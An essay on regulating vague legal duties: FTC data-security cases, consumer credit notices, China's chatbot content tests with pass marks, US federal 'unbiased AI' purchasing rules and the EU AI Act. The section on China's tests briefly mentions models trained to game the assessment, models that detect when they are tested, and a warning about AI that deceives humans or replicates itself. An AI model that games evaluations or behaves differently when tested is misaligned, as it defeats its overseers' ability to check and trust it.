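State attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance law as well as their own states' laws. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had not done enough to prevent its automated underwriting from unfairly harming Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that it had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for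 refusing them loans. The company agreed to test its models, adopt written policies on AI and report to her office.

Earnest's inputs included the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended. The CFPB's main form has no matching entry, so a lender that refused someone because of this rate would have to write it under "Other". The applicant would then learn that other borrowers' defaults had counted against her.

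The settlement shows that a state will pursue lenders that give inadequate reasons when the federal regulator steps back. But it is weak evidence of how much such reasons cost a lender, because most of the case concerned discrimination and no judge ruled on whether Earnest's letters broke the law. Applicants can also sue under the Act for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a large bank, these sums are trivial compared with the GDPR's maximum fines.

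### Cheap to check, but not always informative

An examiner can take a sample of refused applications and quickly find letters that are late, missing or obviously vague. If the lender uses a points-based scorecard, she can also recalculate the shortfalls and see whether they match the stated reasons. The Vienna court needed an expert and a ruling from the EU court in Luxembourg before it could make the same check for one phone contract. With a complex model, the examiner can still check the date and wording of a letter in minutes, but she must test the model to find out whether the reasons are true.

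A true reason helps some applicants much more than others. "Bankruptcy" is very useful to someone who has never been bankrupt, because it reveals a mistake. If the lender used a credit report, its letter must also name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. She can therefore act on the information, which Edwards and Veale feared people would be unable to do under the GDPR.

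"Length of employment" is much less useful to the applicant in the table. She cannot learn from it that she was 50 points short, or that she would gain only 25 by matching the length of employment of people who just passed. She might stay in the same job for two more years and still be refused. A statement of what changes would have led to a different result, as the Court of Justice suggested, would be more useful to her. She also cannot detect discrimination from a single letter.

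The trade-off is still reasonable for ordinary lending. Millions of people are told why they were refused credit without having to ask or hire a lawyer, and some of them can correct an error. The GDPR offers a better explanation, but mainly to people who request it and can afford to dispute the reply.

Such a short checklist was possible because lenders kept making the same decision based on the same few facts, such as an applicant's job, income, debts and address. Officials could describe each fact in words an ordinary person would understand. Because there were millions of refusals, working out the wording in advance was also worthwhile, as Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would predict. The checklist required agreement only on how to describe the usual grounds for refusing a loan, not on what a good explanation is in general.

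New kinds of data are hard to fit into this checklist. A model may use a pattern in someone's bank transactions that has no ordinary name, and the lender may then choose "Other" and write something vague. Colorado has added a different duty, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies. An applicant who receives several hundred entries may find a wrong address or someone else's debt, but she will still need the reasons for the refusal to know which entries mattered.

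## Reasonable data security in the United States: meaning built from complaints and settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, based its demand for "reasonable" data security on a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which does not mention computers. When the FTC began making this demand, companies that held personal data had no government form to follow, unlike American lenders, who can copy their reasons for refusing credit from one. The FTC worked out what the duty required mostly by accusing companies one at a time and settling with them.

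### From broken promises to unfair security

The ban grew out of a 1914 law against "unfair methods of competition". Congress chose not to list the methods. A Senate committee explained that if Congress wrote 20 of them into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, recounts this explanation in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). In 1938 Congress extended the ban to practices that harm consumers.

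The FTC's early definition of "unfair" asked, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous. In 1978 the agency used it to propose banning all advertising aimed at children. Congress responded by cutting off its funding, which closed it for several days. The FTC then narrowed its definition in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress put a version of that test into the statute in 1994. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

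1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it

The FTC's first data security cases alleged deception, which did not require this test. A company might, for example, have promised to protect data and failed to do so. But a company can avoid a deception charge by promising nothing. From 2005, according to the digital rights group CDT (2017), the FTC therefore argued that poor security was also unfair, whatever a company had said about it.

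Suppose a hotel chain stores the card details of 300,000 guests, and a theft would cost each guest $20, or $6 million in total. Guests cannot inspect the chain's network before they book, so they cannot avoid the risk. They also pay for better security through higher room prices.

| Missing measure | Yearly chance of a theft | Expected loss avoided each year | Yearly cost | Is leaving it out unfair? |
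|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Falls from 10% to 2% | 8% of $6 million = $480,000 | $150,000 | Probably |
| Round-the-clock monitoring, added to the firewall | Falls from 2% to 1% | 1% of $6 million = $60,000 | $400,000 | Probably not |

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the probabilities. If the firewall cut the chance of a theft only from 2.5% to 0.5%, it would save guests $120,000, which is less than the firewall costs, and the chain could lawfully do without it. The chain and the FTC could easily disagree in good faith by that much about the probabilities.

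### Settlements that lawyers read as precedent

Courts rarely had the chance to settle such disagreements because hardly any cases reached them. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, counted more than 170 privacy complaints, including those about data security, and found that the FTC had settled or dropped virtually all of them. Only one had produced a judicial opinion. Most ended in a consent order, in which a company accepts the FTC's terms without admitting that it broke the law.

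Companies had good reasons to settle. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, so companies that settled usually paid nothing and avoided an expensive lawsuit. In return, they typically agreed to run a security programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years. More than half of the orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed lasted 20 years. The FTC could hardly write general rules instead, because Congress had made the agency's usual rulemaking procedure extremely slow.

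Solove and Hartzog argued that these settlements worked much like common law, which judges build case by case. Privacy lawyers studied each new order and used it to advise clients. A former FTC lawyer told them that the agency's internal memos cited earlier complaints and orders to justify new cases. The complaints added up to a fairly detailed list of bad practices, including storing sensitive data unencrypted, leaving known weaknesses unfixed and keeping data longer than needed. The vague duty had become more like a rule, as Kaplow would expect, although he had in mind precedents set by judges rather than settlements.

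A settlement, however, binds only the company that signs it. Congress made this explicit in 1994. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly engages in a practice the agency has already condemned in an order against someone else, but only if that order was "other than a consent order". The FTC repeats this limit when it explains the notices it sends to warn companies about such practices.

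Critics also said that the settlements were poor guidance. A typical complaint listed several failures that were unreasonable "taken together", so a company that had fixed five of seven could not tell whether its security was reasonable.

Solove and Hartzog accepted that the settlements were not formally binding precedent. Their account of how lawyers behave is convincing, although it relies partly on privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, who have reason to consider the settlements important. It is less convincing as evidence of what the statute requires, because a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak if fighting it would cost more, and other companies then treat the settlement as law.

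Companies can be fined for breaking a consent order, but the fine can be small relative to their revenue. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then the FTC's largest privacy fine, for violating an earlier order. Google's revenue the year before was $37.9 billion, so the fine equaled about five hours of revenue.

### Wyndham: enough notice from a vague statute

The hotel company Wyndham fought the FTC's complaint in court. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the complaint, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that had developed the system.

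Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity. It said such authority would also let the agency sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The Third Circuit replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped should hardly be immune from liability.

Wyndham's better argument was that it lacked fair notice, because the FTC had never issued rules on what security a hotel company needed. The judges first asked whether Wyndham needed to know the FTC's interpretation of the statute or a court's. In 2015 courts still applied *Chevron* deference, so an agency could often choose a stricter reading of an unclear statute than a judge would, and could change it under a new president. Companies subject to such a reading therefore had a right to know it with "ascertainable certainty".

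Wyndham wanted this protection, but by the court's count it had also insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The judges accepted that position, which meant that they would interpret the statute themselves and Wyndham needed notice only of what the statute meant.

That standard is much easier to meet. A civil law that regulates business fails it only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Under the three-part test, a company at least knows to compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of preventing it. The court accepted that some cases would be close, but held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

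The case against Wyndham looked clear. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network and no encryption for some customer files. Wyndham had already been hacked twice when the third attack came. The FTC had also published a security guidebook in 2007 advising against many of these practices. In 2006, it had issued a complaint against the card processor CardSystems in which every allegation closely resembled one against Wyndham.

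The judges agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for learning what the law required, because the orders contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. The judges gave more weight to the complaints, in which the commissioners had said what they thought was wrong. This supports only part of Solove and Hartzog's argument, because the court treated the complaints as warnings, not as precedents, and acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read them.

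The ruling came early in the case, when the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so they never decided whether Wyndham had broken the law. The company settled in December 2015. Under the settlement, it could show that its programme was adequate by passing yearly audits against the payment card industry's own technical standard. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity.

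### LabMD: an order too vague to enforce

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did not allow staff to install music-sharing programs such as LimeWire, but someone installed it on the billing manager's computer, probably the manager herself. LimeWire exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The security company Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

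In 2013 the FTC accused LabMD of unreasonable security. The agency's administrative judge dismissed the case because he saw no proof of substantial injury, but the commissioners overruled him in 2016. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least 20 years.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia set the order aside. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been unfair. They then imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order:

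1. The FTC asks a judge to punish LabMD because its programme lacks some measure, *x*.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*. An equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees.
3. The order does not mention *x*, so nothing in it helps the judge choose between them. The FTC therefore cannot prove a violation by "clear and convincing" evidence, as it must.
4. If the judge orders LabMD to add *x* anyway, she has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC can come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect managing the company.

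The third step is less obvious than the court suggested. Juries in medical malpractice cases regularly choose between experts who disagree about reasonable care. But a patient who sues only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, while the FTC would have to meet a higher standard of proof. The penalties were also severe, at up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, so a year of good-faith disagreement about *x* could have cost LabMD about $15 million.

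The Eleventh Circuit suggested that it might have upheld a narrower order, such as one requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. LabMD could have understood that order, and an inspector could have checked compliance quickly. But the order would not have addressed other risks, such as stolen passwords or unencrypted laptops.

Commentators disagreed about how much uncertainty the ruling had created. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, the court had seemingly avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by not deciding whether the security was unfair. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, argued that the ruling created more confusion about the FTC's authority, partly because the judges discussed that authority briefly without ruling on it.

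### Why an order must be more specific than a statute

"Reasonable" security was clear enough in *Wyndham* because it described a duty that everyone owes under a statute, but too vague in *LabMD* because it was used in an order to one company.

A statute has to cover hotels, laboratories and businesses that do not exist yet, so Congress cannot list every security measure in it. A company accused of violating it can argue about what was reasonable before facing any penalty. By the time the FTC issues an order, however, it has investigated the company's network and knows what went wrong. If the order only repeats the word "reasonable", the company has to argue about its meaning again, this time at the risk of daily penalties.

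A legislature could therefore require AI developers to take reasonable care over alignment, and a court might well find that clear enough. But an order telling one developer to keep its model "reasonably aligned" would probably fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. Regulators can accuse a company of breaching a vague duty before they decide what the duty means, but they have to decide before they order the company to comply.

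### More detailed orders and the 2021 Safeguards Rule

Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides with LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* said the ruling might lead the FTC to write more specific orders, and it did. Data security orders from 2019 required particular safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing security updates. They also required a senior manager to certify compliance every year. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, cited *LabMD* as one reason for the changes.

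Specific orders can go out of date, especially over 20 years. The statute partly addresses this by letting the FTC change an order when facts or law change, and by requiring it to answer a company's request for a change within 120 days.

The FTC also added detail to the Safeguards Rule, which sets security requirements for financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. Congress had told the agency in 1999 to set these requirements. The original rule, which Solove and Hartzog summarise, was nearly as general as the FTC's order against LabMD. The FTC rewrote it in 2021, borrowing heavily from New York's regulation for banks and insurers, and most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023.

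| Subject | Original rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name one or more employees to coordinate the programme | Name one qualified person, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year |
| Risks | Identify reasonably foreseeable risks | Put the risk assessment in writing, with criteria for judging the risks |
| Safeguards | Control the risks identified | Encrypt customer data, require a second proof of identity at login, and generally delete data within two years of last use |
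| Testing | Test or monitor regularly | Monitor continuously, or simulate an attack every year and scan for weaknesses every six months |

An examiner can check most of the right-hand column without deciding what is reasonable, but the rule still leaves room for judgement. For example, the qualified person may approve an equivalent to the second proof of identity. Businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements.

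The FTC could be this specific because security engineers already agreed on much of the content. Companies could buy encryption and login checks, and years of breaches had shown what happened without them. Even so, the FTC did not adopt the detailed rule until 16 years after it first called poor security unfair, and at that point it still had no power to fine a company for a first violation.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

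The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the judicial deference to agencies that had shaped the argument about notice in *Wyndham*. Judges now interpret unclear statutes themselves, but they must still respect a statute that gives an agency discretion. The Court mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that can give an agency this discretion.

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The case depended on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". Under the old approach, courts had accepted both answers from the same agency at different times. The Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service, which left the agency without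 the power to impose the rules.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that a trial judge need not follow the FCC's view that a ban on junk faxes excludes faxes received through an online service. But in August a divided Sixth Circuit panel upheld the FCC's rule that phone companies must report breaches of customers' personal data. The majority relied on a statutory ban on "unjust or unreasonable" practices, which is about as vague as the FTC's statute. An agency can therefore still base a technical duty on a broad word if judges independently agree that the word covers it.

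The FTC's position is probably similar. Congress deliberately left the FTC to develop the meaning of "unfair", and *Loper Bright* seems to preserve that kind of discretion. But judges will decide for themselves where the three-part test limits it. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret their own states' consumer protection laws, including the general unfairness law behind California's suit against OpenAI.

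Companies also lose some protection under the new approach. The Third Circuit reserved stricter notice for cases in which a court defers to an agency. If judges now interpret the statute themselves, a company is usually entitled, under *Wyndham*'s reasoning, only to notice of what the statute means. It can ask a judge to reject the FTC's view of reasonable security, but it will find it harder to argue that the FTC should have explained that view first.

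## Legal duties about a model's values: China's content tests and US federal purchasing

China and the United States both impose legal duties concerning the values an AI model expresses. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A US order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Chinese duty became a test with pass marks within eight months, while the American one became a set of documents and contract terms.

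### China's list of 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require chatbots, image generators and similar services to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's list of these values has twelve entries, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. An engineer cannot tell from the list whether a chatbot's answer about Chinese history is acceptable.

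Under Article 17 of the Measures, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards-setting, the technical document TC260-003 gave this assessment a clear standard. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the document in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A longer version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same main thresholds (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

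Neither document is a statute, and the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists the national standard as only "recommended". But under TC260-003, companies are to assess themselves by its methods and submit the report when they file, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it, as European companies do with voluntary technical standards.

Both documents list the same 31 risks.

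| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
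| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Many of these risks would also worry a regulator in Europe or America. The first category is different. It reduces the Measures' requirement that companies uphold a set of values to a check for whether an answer contains any of eight kinds of forbidden content. Some of the eight, such as "false and harmful information", are still vague, so somebody has to judge each answer before a score can be calculated.

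### How a chatbot passes or fails

The company builds three banks of test questions and draws a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
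| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Human reviewers grade one sample of 1,000 answers, and software grades another using keywords or a trained classifier. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a company should not be able to pass this part by filtering out bad answers.

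The third bank stops companies from making a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. The model has to answer nearly all of them, and to pass the first test as well, its answers must not harm the national image.

Suppose the reviewers rate 930 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers as acceptable, and the software rates 945 as acceptable. It refuses 284 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and 12 of the 300 it should answer.

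- **Acceptable answers:** 93% and 94.5%, both above 90%
- **Correct refusals:** 284/300 = 94.7%, below 95%
- **Wrongful refusals:** 12/300 = 4%, below the 5% cap

The chatbot needed 285 correct refusals and fails by one. The company retrains it to be more cautious. The retrained chatbot refuses 290 of the questions it should refuse (96.7%), but also 17 of those it should answer (5.7%), and fails again. To pass, the company has to make the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

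Each threshold covers all the risks combined, which makes it less strict on any single risk. A company can meet the minimum with 50 questions on ethnic discrimination in its bank of 2,000. If the chatbot answers all 50 unacceptably, its score falls by about 2.5 percentage points. In the bank of questions the chatbot should refuse, 20 out of 500 may concern the same risk, and answering all 20 lowers its score by about 4 points. A chatbot that handled everything else perfectly would usually pass both tests while failing completely on ethnic discrimination.

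Chance also affects whether a chatbot passes. Suppose a chatbot would refuse 470 of the 500 questions it should refuse, or 94%. It would still pass about one time in six on a random sample of 300. The assessment method doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, and with three samples the chatbot would have roughly a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The documents also set limits on training data. A company must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Unlike tests of a model's answers, these limits affect what the model can learn.

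### Who sets and marks the exam

The company writes the questions, decides how to recognise each risk and marks the answers, unless it hires an outside assessor. Under TC260-003, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legality. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles. Regulators can therefore identify who is responsible if the report is false.

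A company can file even if it fails part of the assessment. TC260-003 requires a verdict on each provision, and if the company fails some of them, the report's conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements. The company can argue that another measure achieves the same effect, or explain how it will comply later. The 2025 standard is stricter about individual items, since missing one required result makes the whole item non-compliant. But its refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% pass mark is in the main text.

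The pass marks are well documented, but it is much harder to find out what officials do with the reports. Neither document describes an official retest or says whether officials must reject a filing that only partially meets the requirements. There is also little public evidence of how many filings they refuse and why. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards in their rush to release new models. It adds that China's standards body has often delayed publishing its standards.

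Several of the companies that take the test helped draft the 2025 standard that sets it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. Edelman found that American employers shaped discrimination law through their own procedures. In China, companies helped draft the procedure from the start, though the government had already chosen the political content.

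### Training for the test and controlling speech

A company can train its model to pass the assessment. The 2025 standard recommends building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It is sensible to fix dangerous answers this way, but the standard does not require companies to keep these practice questions separate from the assessment questions. A model trained on the assessment questions may score well on them and still give forbidden answers when a user phrases a question differently. Monthly updates to the question banks reduce this problem only if the new questions differ meaningfully from the old ones. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which weakens any duty that relies on test scores.

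The more serious criticism is political. According to CSET, the standards reflect the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Under a ban on "harming the national image", an accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt official could count as a failure, so a higher score may mean a less truthful model.

The Chinese government instead argues, in the introduction to the 2025 standard, that generative AI is useful but creates many new cybersecurity risks, so minimum safety requirements are urgent. That reason is convincing for privacy, fraud and dangerous medical advice, but it does not justify treating criticism of the state as a safety failure.

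### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
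- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives examples of what the government wanted to prevent. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, but produced such images for other races. These are failures of accuracy or equal treatment, and a government has good reason not to buy a model that has them.

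The US order applies to government purchases and acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A developer that refuses the terms can still sell to everyone else. Chinese companies must meet their duty even if they have no government customers.

Trump also told the budget office to avoid detailed prescriptions and to let vendors show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). A vendor that instructs its model to avoid certain political topics could disclose the instruction instead of removing it. But disclosure might not excuse a model that manipulates its answers, because the principle's ban on manipulation has no exception for openness.

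### What vendors must document

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued its guidance in December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, M-26-04, is Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy
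2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test results
3. guides or tutorials for users
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Major developers already publish most of the required information for other customers, and an email inbox can satisfy the fourth requirement. None of the four requires a measurement of political bias.

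An agency planning a riskier use, such as a public chatbot, can ask the vendor for more information, including the system prompt, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations, so a developer that adjusted a model to pass China's content test might have to disclose those adjustments.

Vought mentions prompt pairs on political topics as an example of a bias test. A tester might ask a model for a speech supporting a tax cut and then for one opposing it, and repeat this for 100 policies. If the model writes 98 of the 100 speeches that favour Democratic positions and 90 of the 100 that favour Republican ones, the gap is 8 percentage points. The memorandum sets no maximum gap and does not specify whether testers should also compare the speeches' length, tone or quality. Two vendors could therefore measure the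 same model differently and report opposite results.

Agencies should make the requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency terminates after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the executive order also makes the vendor pay for decommissioning the model. Material terms can also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid, so a vendor takes a greater risk by submitting a false document than by honestly reporting a biased answer.

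The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What agencies wrote into contracts in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy issued a complete contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Under the clause, the model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The vendor has to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the model still complies. If the vendor breaks the clause and does not fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, record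 the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or end the contract.

This clause is more precise than the executive order about when neutrality applies, but it worsens the conflict between the two principles. "Any viewpoint" includes the view that vaccines cause autism. A truthful model must disadvantage that view, and a strict reading of the clause would count this as bias. The clause also does not cover the contractors that manage most of the department's national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

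The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, changed its approach more than once. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March and copied both principles almost word for word. The final clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes how much had changed.

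| | Draft of March 2026 | Final clause of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor's duty** | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual, accurate and objective |
| **Ban on building in partisan judgements** | Yes | No |
| **Government's own tests** | Bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors | The same |
| **Suspending use** | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
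| **Decommissioning costs after termination for breach** | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order that costs $800,000 to decommission, the vendor would now pay no more than $500,000.

The March draft also prohibited models from refusing the government's requests because of the vendor's own policies, whereas China's test fails a model that refuses too few questions. GSA later removed the prohibition from the draft, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

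GSA's clause no longer bans partisan judgements, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it if it dislikes the results, without proving a breach. Vague wording is therefore less of an obstacle for the government as a customer than it was for the FTC as a regulator. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the FTC's order against LabMD because a judge could not enforce a duty as vague as "reasonable" security. Vagueness matters more if an agency wants to terminate for breach and recover costs, because the vendor can then dispute whether its efforts were reasonable.

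M-26-04 still requires contracts to address both principles, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own terms on neutrality. The Pentagon published templates for such terms on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official who issued them called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to its purchases. Two agencies could therefore buy the same model under different definitions of neutrality.

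### No agreed measure of neutrality

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's June draft, which still contained the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). EPIC and three other civil society groups called the principles technically infeasible and poorly defined. They pointed out that the draft relied on ideas such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. If the government then applied its own benchmarks, it could decide for itself which models complied, and could push developers to change them to suit the current administration.

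The complaint about measurement is strong. A developer can test whether a model treats matching requests alike, but people disagree about which requests match and which facts are settled. The order also undermines its claim to neutrality by naming DEI, a cause associated with one side of American politics, as its only example of a dogma. M-26-04 restates the principle without the example, but GSA restored it in the March draft.

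The risk of political pressure is real but harder to judge. A government must choose what to buy, and may reasonably want accurate answers from a chatbot that advises the public. But developers often sell the same underlying model to everyone, so a change made to keep a federal contract may also affect private users. The final GSA clause reduces this risk by dropping the ban on partisan judgements. Some risk remains because GSA's March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, and a vendor that cannot see a test may guess what officials want to hear.

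### A score or a file

China uses a test score as a proxy for a model's values, which gives companies a clear target. An inspector with access to the model could rerun the test in a few days. US federal purchasing relies mainly on documents, and an official can check that these are complete but cannot easily use them to decide whether the model complies. But the documents may include the vendor's instructions to the model, which can reveal a deliberate bias that a sample of answers would miss.

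Each government could improve its method by borrowing from the other. Chinese officials would learn more from a score if they also knew which questions the company had used in training. American agencies would learn more from a vendor's bias tests if they agreed on and published a common set of prompt pairs, though vendors could then train for those too. Neither change would settle who should decide which political answers are acceptable.

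Both duties also concern only a narrow part of alignment, namely what a model says about politics, history and people, which officials can turn into questions fairly easily. In 2024, TC260 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or replicate or modify itself. These dangers are much closer to what alignment researchers worry about, but the committee set no test or pass mark for them, and the numbered requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat the warning.

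## The EU AI Act: technical standards for high-risk systems and a code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with the risk of losing control of them, a risk for which China's standards committee set no test. It also requires that people can understand and oversee AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. Legislators relied on technical standards from private standards bodies to supply the details for high-risk uses, and on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into chatbots and agents.

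In 2026 legislators postponed most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### Articles 13 and 14: understanding and overseeing a high-risk system

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, counts software as high-risk if it sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses borrowers. It explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, so they may struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Under the law, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

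Article 13 requires a provider to make its system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants out of 100, and one applicant gets 71. The recruiter needs to know whether 71 is a probability, a rank or a number of points, how often applicants with similar scores turned out to be suitable, and whether the provider tested the software on people changing careers. The provider can put all this in a manual without anyone studying the model's internal computation, so Article 13 requires much less than what researchers call interpretability.

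The manual must state the system's accuracy and known limits, among other things. It must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The article does not settle whether a provider may sell a system without such features. A provider could read "where applicable" as permission, but an inspector could reply that a recruiter can't use a score appropriately if she has no idea why an applicant got it.

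Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it automatically, overrule it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect by face recognition, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law exempts police or border authorities.

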